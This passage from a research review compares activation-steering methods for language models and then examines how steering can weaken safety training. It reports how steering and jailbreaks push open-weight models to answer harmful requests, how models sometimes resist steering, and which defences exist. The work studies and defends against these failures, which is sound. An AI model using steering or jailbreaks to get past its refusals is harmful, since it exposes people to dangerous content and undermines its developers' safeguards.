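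MERA was also at a disadvantage, because Vogels and colleagues tuned its threshold only on spam messages and then used it for everything else, whereas Hedström and colleagues calibrate it for each task. The threshold here is a position along the mean difference vector, so its meaning depends on the vector's length, which varies by behaviour and layer.

### Longer replies

The ranking changed when the models wrote full replies. Vogels and colleagues tested three behaviours, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply showed the desired one. The table gives SPI and perplexity, averaged over the six models. For the harmful requests, "success" meant that the model answered instead of refusing.

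| Method | Hallucination | Short-term reward | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.25 / 4.5 | 0.52 / 3.9 | 0.86 / 5.8 |
| MERA | 0.27 / 4.8 | 0.49 / 3.7 | −0.22 / 14.5 |
| Fixed, 1.5 | 0.06 / 4.2 | 0.09 / 3.6 | 0.66 / 5.9 |
| Fixed, 1 | 0.06 / 4.2 | 0.05 / 3.6 | 0.84 / 5.1 |

On the first two behaviours, both calculated rules changed the replies far more than the fixed coefficients, with little effect on perplexity. On harmful requests, a fixed coefficient of 1 did almost as well as in-distribution steering and produced more predictable text. MERA's formula failed on these requests, scoring −1 in both Llama models, with perplexities of 13.6 and 27.5.

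One explanation that fits these results is that a coefficient of 1 happened to be about right for the refusal vector and too weak for the other two, while the calculated rules adjusted to all three vectors, except where MERA's borrowed threshold was far off. If so, much of the advantage of calculating the strength came from adjusting it to each behaviour rather than to each input, and tuning a separate fixed coefficient for each behaviour could have given some of the same benefit. Vogels and colleagues didn't include such a baseline.

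### MERA with its own calibration

Hedström and colleagues tested MERA as they intended it to work, on five tasks: yes-or-no questions, spam detection, sentiment, and high-school and professional questions from MMLU. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For each model and task, they read the answer both from the model's prediction straight after the prompt and from the first valid answer in the text it then wrote. This gives 60 scores per method.

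They also applied MERA's threshold rule to three kinds of direction and compared each result with adding the same direction at a fixed strength. The error probe predicts how wrong the model's answer will be, and the logistic probe predicts which label the model will choose. The averages and counts in the table come from their 60 published scores.

| Direction | Average SPI, fixed | Losses, fixed | Average SPI, threshold | Losses, threshold |
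|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error probe | −0.02 | 13 | 0.18 | 2 |
| Mean difference | −0.01 | 25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Logistic probe | −0.10 | 25 | 0.02 | 0 |

(Some rows in the published results are exact copies of others, including the fixed error and logistic probes on professional MMLU questions, so the baseline averages may contain copying errors.)

The threshold rule did better in all three rows and made a model worse only twice, with a score of −0.01 each time. Some of its gains were large. On spam detection, MERA removed up to 87% of a model's errors when it used the error probe. But 34 of the 60 scores with the error probe were exactly zero, as were 45 of 60 with the mean difference and 54 of 60 with the logistic probe. Many of these zeros probably come from MERA abstaining.

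Most of the safety comes from abstention, which doesn't depend on adapting the strength to the input. A fixed coefficient could go through the same calibration and would then also avoid most losses. Hedström and colleagues use fixed vectors without this calibration. They also apply the fixed mean difference at one layer but the threshold version at all layers.

Few studies test the logistic probe, the kind of classifier GCAV uses, with both fixed and calculated strengths. At a fixed strength, its results varied widely, from −1.00 to 0.88. The threshold rarely allowed any steering. So calibration correctly limited the use of a risky direction, but the calculated strength didn't make that direction useful. This probe predicted the model's own label rather than a concept such as toxicity, so the result may not carry over to GCAV's classifiers.

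### Using the probability as a dial

A cleaner test keeps an existing steering method as it is and changes only how strongly it acts on each token. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) do this in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, which describes a method called DSAS. At each layer, they train a logistic regression to distinguish activations of unwanted text from those of neutral text. The classifier's probability, h, then sets the share of the steering that each token receives:

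e′ = (1 − h)·e + h·T(e)

where T(e) is the activation after full steering. If full steering adds λ·v, this simplifies to e′ = e + h·λ·v. The strength is therefore λ multiplied by the probability that the token's activation resembles unwanted text.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the classifier on only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, and use another 32 harmless sentences to help define the steering. To prevent the classifier from separating so few sentences by chance, they first reduce the activations to five dimensions with PCA. They also average the activations over each sentence, because it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic.

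Like the minimal shift, this rule uses a classifier, but it responds differently to high scores. The table compares the rules for a classifier whose weights have length 5, with a target probability of 0.1 for the minimal shift and λ = 2 for the others. All the pushes are away from the concept.

| Logit | Probability | Fixed coefficient | DSAS | Minimal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.09 | 0 |
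| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 |

DSAS never steers with a strength above λ, so an extreme activation can't trigger an extreme shift. The limit also means DSAS can't guarantee where the activation ends up. Someone still has to choose λ, just as with a fixed coefficient.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied DSAS to three kinds of steering: the mean difference; Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which pushes activations at right angles to a classifier's boundary; and LinEAS, which learns a scaling factor and an offset for each entry of the activation. They tried a range of strengths for every method and reported the lowest toxicity reached while perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences stayed within 5% of the original model's and accuracy on MMLU within 3%. The table shows toxicity in percent.

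| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Mean difference, fixed | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Mean difference, DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI, fixed | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI, DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS, fixed | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS, DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

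Scaling the strength lowered toxicity in all nine pairs, by 18% to 65%. Each pair uses the same direction and layers, and the fixed strength was tuned, so this is good evidence that adapting the strength to each token can help. All nine DSAS results were also better than MERA's. Against CAST, a simpler method that switches a fixed strength on or off for each input, DSAS won six of nine comparisons.

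The MERA row is a rough check on the minimal shift itself. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues describe MERA as an adaptive form of ITI, and MERA left 19% to 34% less toxicity than fixed ITI. But a fixed push along the mean difference did about as well as MERA, slightly worse in one model and slightly better in two. In this test, changing the direction helped about as much as calculating the strength. This is consistent with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept is often a poor one for steering.

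The limit on side effects favours any method that leaves neutral text alone. Wikipedia sentences and exam questions are rarely toxic, so the classifier turns the steering nearly off and the model behaves almost as usual. A user can therefore raise λ much further before reaching the limit. This is an advantage for users who want both clean text and an intact model, but it doesn't show how good the strongly steered replies are.

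In a second experiment, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. On an unrelated story opening, fixed steering with the mean difference or ITI made the model write about programming, and fixed steering with LinEAS made it write about an ancient Chinese text. With DSAS, the model continued the story under all three methods, even at twice the overall strength. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, however, the mean difference with DSAS removed the bananas but produced a garbled passage about text files.

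Learning the classifier and the LinEAS steering together, instead of one after the other, lowered toxicity further in Gemma, to between 0.9% and 1.6% depending on the version. In both Qwen models it did slightly worse than the two-step approach.

### Learning the coefficient from examples

Instead of taking the strength from a concept classifier, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) train it directly on the text the model should write. Their method, from *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, is called CLAS. It keeps the steering direction d fixed and calculates

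e′ = e + (c·e + c0)·d

where c is a vector as long as the activation and c0 is a single number, with separate values at each layer. Training starts with both at zero and adjusts them so that the steered model gives a higher probability to example completions. Ten pairs of prompts and completions per task are enough. The strength can change from one token to the next and can also become negative, so a single direction can make one part of a reply more positive and another part more negative.

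Whenever GCAV's minimal shift isn't zero, its strength is (s0 − b − w·e)/||w||. CLAS would calculate the same strength with c = −w/||w||, c0 = (s0 − b)/||w|| and the CAV as its direction. GCAV takes these values from the classifier and the target probability, while CLAS learns the values that best produce the example text, so it doesn't depend on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. But CLAS has no rule that sets the strength to zero where no steering is needed, so it can only learn to keep the strength near zero there.

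Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with a fixed coefficient in four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using the same steering directions for both methods. The 11 tasks included positive sentiment, step-by-step mathematics, translation and writing solutions in C++, with 50 test prompts each. They chose the fixed coefficient with a grid search, generating and scoring text at each value. CLAS had the higher average accuracy in every model, whether the direction came from the mean difference, a logistic regression or another probe, the Recursive Feature Machine. CLAS was also much faster to tune, because training it doesn't require generating text.

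The CLAS paper concludes that the gain comes from adapting to the context. This is plausible, but CLAS also differed from the fixed method in two other ways. It could learn a different coefficient for each layer, while the fixed method used one for all layers. It also learned from every word of the example completions, while the grid search for the fixed coefficient used only an overall score. Comparing CLAS with a version that learns c0 at each layer but keeps c at zero would separate the effect of context from the effects of these two differences.

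The same experiments included DSAS, which did no better than the fixed coefficient and sometimes did worse. Hsu and colleagues infer that adapting the strength isn't enough alone, and they attribute the result to DSAS using a single overall strength for all layers.

The apparent conflict with the toxicity results may come from how each study measures success. The toxicity study's measure includes leaving neutral text unchanged. In Hsu and colleagues' main test, the model should show the target behaviour on every prompt, so there is little to gain from a classifier that detects when steering isn't needed, and a low probability can only weaken steering that was needed. On this reading, both results support using a classifier to decide *whether* to steer. There is less evidence that its probability is also the right guide to *how much* to steer, and a coefficient trained on the desired output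 seems to set the strength better.

### Results that change with the model

No strength rule has worked equally well across models, and results differ on which models are easy to steer. In Vogels and colleagues' benchmark, the Gemma models responded most and the Qwen models least. In Hedström and colleagues' tests of MERA with the error probe, the two Qwen models did better, averaging 0.25 and 0.27, while the two Gemma models averaged 0.14 and 0.05. The tasks and some of the model sizes differ, so how easily a model responds probably depends on the task as much as on the model family.

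Results can differ even for the same model and task. Both studies applied MERA's threshold along a mean difference in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, using the same collection of spam messages. Vogels and colleagues report an SPI of 0.74, and Hedström and colleagues report zero. The most likely reason is that Hedström and colleagues' safety margin made the method abstain from steering, though they also chose the examples for the mean difference differently. Choices such as the safety margin and the examples can matter more than the formula for the strength.

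No method helped much on harder tasks. With the error probe, MERA's average SPI was 0.38 on spam detection and 0.28 on yes-or-no questions, but only 0.03 on high-school exam questions and 0.02 on professional ones. This fits the finding of Tan and colleagues that contrastive activation addition couldn't steer many behaviours at any strength, since no rule for choosing the strength can help with such behaviours.

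## Can the same calculation weaken a model's safety training?

In published work on open-weight models, classifier-guided steering can make safety-trained models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. This works better when the classifier also determines the steering strength and layers. Steering for harmless purposes can also weaken refusal, by amounts that vary widely between models and concepts.

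The formula for steering strength applies to harmfulness as it does to any other concept. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) report that a linear classifier distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with high accuracy across layers. If a model refuses whenever a score such as w·e passes a threshold, steering that lowers the score below that threshold makes the later layers process a harmful request as harmless. Any steering direction that isn't at right angles to w changes the score, even if it represents something unrelated, such as a writing style.

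This argument assumes that the model uses roughly the same direction as the classifier, which isn't guaranteed. On Liu's medical questions, a probe could partly detect the errors, but steering didn't correct them. So if a linear classifier can detect a safety concept, linear steering may be able to change it, but only an experiment can show whether it can.

### Open weights and hosted models

*Genesis Steering* (2026) points out that steering requires white-box access, meaning the ability to read and change the model's activations. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has this access. The paper also finds that its vectors can make a model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones.

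Users of a hosted model normally only send and receive text, so they can't steer it. The provider can, and may do so for good reasons, such as getting the model to follow instructions more reliably. If the steering also makes the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, an attacker can benefit without knowing anything about the steering. Xiong and colleagues study this case, in which the provider controls the steering and the attacker sees only the replies.

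### What counts as a successful attack

Counting the harmful requests a model no longer refuses is the easiest way to measure damage to its safety training, but it overstates the damage if steering has also made the text incoherent or useless. Suppose a steered model fails to refuse 60 of 100 harmful requests, but 35 of those replies are repeated fragments and another 15 are too vague to help anyone. The success rate based on refusals is 60%, but only 10% of the replies could help an attacker. This gap tends to grow with steering strength, so the method that damages the model most can score highest.

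Better measures examine the content of the reply. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort replies into safe, jailbroken (harmful) and incomprehensible. Xiong and colleagues used a classifier that checks whether a reply is both harmful and relevant to the request. Neither method shows that a fluent, relevant answer is correct.

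A low attack success rate can also be misleading, because a model that refuses every request scores zero. Studies of steering and safety therefore need to count false refusals (refusals of harmless requests).

### Does harmless steering weaken refusal?

Zhang and colleagues published a few examples from GCAV that look reassuring. They steered a model towards each of three topics (children, sport, and film and television) and two styles (formal and informal), and asked it how to make a bomb. The model refused all five times, although when steered towards sport it warned against "dangerous sports equipment".

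Five refusals are very little evidence. Even if they were independent, they would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a model that answers up to 45% of such requests. They also all respond to the same question, which is so obvious that safety training is especially likely to cover it. Zhang and colleagues present these replies as examples of topic and style control and don't report a refusal rate.

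Xiong and colleagues measured the effect on 400 harmful requests in three open-weight chat models. They steered the models towards answering in JSON, a structured data format, and in a separate test towards complying with harmless requests. JSON steering raised the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 11.5%. Compliance steering raised it from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is less surprising because that steering direction came from a contrast between refusing and complying. Compliance steering also had little benefit, since refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to 0%.

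The JSON test is especially relevant because it calculates a strength for each activation. If u is the unit-length mean difference between prompts with and without a request for JSON, the strength is

ε = z − e·u

where z is the average component along u when the prompt does ask for JSON. This resembles GCAV's calculation, but with a target position instead of a target probability, and it has no rule for leaving some activations alone. There was no fixed coefficient for comparison, so the test can't show whether calculating the strength made the damage better or worse. It does show that calculating the strength doesn't prevent it.

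GCAV's rule of not steering when the target is already met probably wouldn't have helped either, because it applies regardless of whether a request is harmful. A harmful request that doesn't mention JSON misses a JSON target just as a harmless one does, so GCAV would steer both.

Xiong and colleagues think that harmless steering weakens refusal mainly by changing the first few words of the reply. Refusals tend to begin with an apology, whereas JSON begins with a bracket, and once the model has begun an answer it tends to continue. Steering did change the model's next-token probabilities most at the start of the reply. They didn't test whether leaving those first tokens unsteered would restore refusal.

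Steering also made deliberate attacks more effective. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, one automated attack, which keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model answers, succeeded on 77% of requests without steering and 89% with JSON steering. Two other attacks gained only 4 and 6 percentage points from JSON steering, or two and three extra successes out of 50 requests.

### Effects in both directions

Li and colleagues tested a wider range of concepts, using fixed multiples of the mean difference in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. On direct requests, the attack success rate usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. The average absolute change was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, depending on the model, and some of that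 must be noise, because random rises and falls don't cancel out in an average of absolute values. With simple jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusal) added, the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50.

Whether steering made attacks easier or harder depended more on the steering vector's direction than on its subject matter. Li and colleagues compared each vector with a "refusal direction", the mean difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. Vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction tended to make attacks easier, and those that pointed partly along it made them harder. With one type of jailbreak, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the models, although the smallest model showed no clear relationship. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model.

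More refusal isn't necessarily an improvement. Steering with a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which lay partly along the refusal direction, made attacks less successful but also sharply increased false refusals.

Subtracting the part of the steering vector that overlaps with the refusal direction reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If the overlap were the whole cause, this should have removed the side effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers recreate the subtracted part.

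### Repairing the steering direction

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learn a single direction to remove from the steering vector. Removing it should make the model refuse harmful requests at least as often as it would without steering, under the constraints that the steering keeps most of its intended effect and false refusals do not rise. They then restore the vector to its original length.

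They steered three models towards corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, averaged over these behaviours and seven kinds of prompt (a plain request and six jailbreaks).

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original steering vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
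| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the learned direction brought attack success back to about the unsteered rate or below, including for three types of jailbreak not used in training. The steering kept 88% of its original effect in Qwen2.5-14B and was slightly stronger than before in the other two models. False refusals on borderline but harmless requests rose by up to about 4 points compared with the original vector.

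Both constraints are necessary. In one Llama test without them, the method lowered attack success only slightly compared with no steering, and false refusals rose by 50 points.

Attack success also depends on steering strength. For direct requests to Llama, the original vectors raised it by 0.4 points at a multiplier of 0.5, by 8.0 at 1 and by 24.4 at 1.5. This favours the smallest shift that has the intended effect. Li and Kasneci used only fixed multipliers, but their repair could be combined with a calculated strength by using the version of the formula that works for any direction.

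### Models that recover from steering

Some models can partly undo steering on their own. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, ICML 2026). In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with advice about standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly sensible explanation, even though the steering was still active.

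Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and in 3.8% of all replies the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, had successful recovery rates below 1%. None of the models restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering. The study tested only one large model, so it can't separate the effect of size from differences in design or training. The count also misses any recovery in which the model returns to the subject without announcing it.

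McKenzie and colleagues looked for a cause by using a sparse autoencoder to find 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic replies. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of replies and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features of similar activity didn't reduce recoveries, which were at about 4.2%. The 26 features contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still happen without them.

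"Noticing" may just mean that the model reads what it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. So reading the text is enough to trigger a restart. But it doesn't fully explain how the steered model then stays on topic, because its text after a correction was more relevant than its text after an on-topic opening of the same length.

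McKenzie and colleagues say that resistance to steering could protect a model from someone who manipulates its activations to cause harm, but could also interfere with steering meant to make the model safer, since the model can't distinguish the two. At a successful recovery rate of 3.8%, neither effect would be large, but an instruction to stop and return to the subject raised the rate to 14.8%.

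McKenzie and colleagues haven't tested steering towards harmful content. Resistance to this steering may be weaker, because a reply that complies with a harmful request is still on topic and doesn't have to contain anything that looks like a mistake.

### Defences

Steering can also strengthen refusal. Adding a refusal vector to every input makes a model refuse too many harmless requests, so *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a matrix that calculates the shift from the activation. The shift is close to zero for harmless prompts and points towards refusal for malicious ones. GCAV's zero shift follows the same principle, but here the decision depends on whether the request is harmful. This defence suits a hosted model, because someone running an open-weight model could leave it out.

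For steering with other aims, Xiong and colleagues suggest including harmful prompts in the data used to produce the steering vector. In preliminary tests, this reduced the damage from compliance steering while keeping its benefits. They also recommend repeating safety tests on the steered model before release and whenever the vector, strength or layers change. When strengths are calculated, changing the target probability changes the strength for many inputs at once, so it should also prompt a new test.

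Training could make the model harder to steer. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and make attacks that remove a single direction less effective. This fits Li and Kasneci's finding that much of the steering side effect remains after one known refusal direction is removed.

Teaching a model to recover has been less successful. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples in which a reply goes off topic, admits the mistake and starts again. The model then restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They didn't steer the model during this training. Doing so might have taught it to resist the steering as well as to announce a correction.

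Some developers steer a model during fine-tuning to stop it from acquiring an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy, but this has its own risks. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that earlier work on this technique measured how well the model kept its abilities, but not whether it still refused harmful requests.
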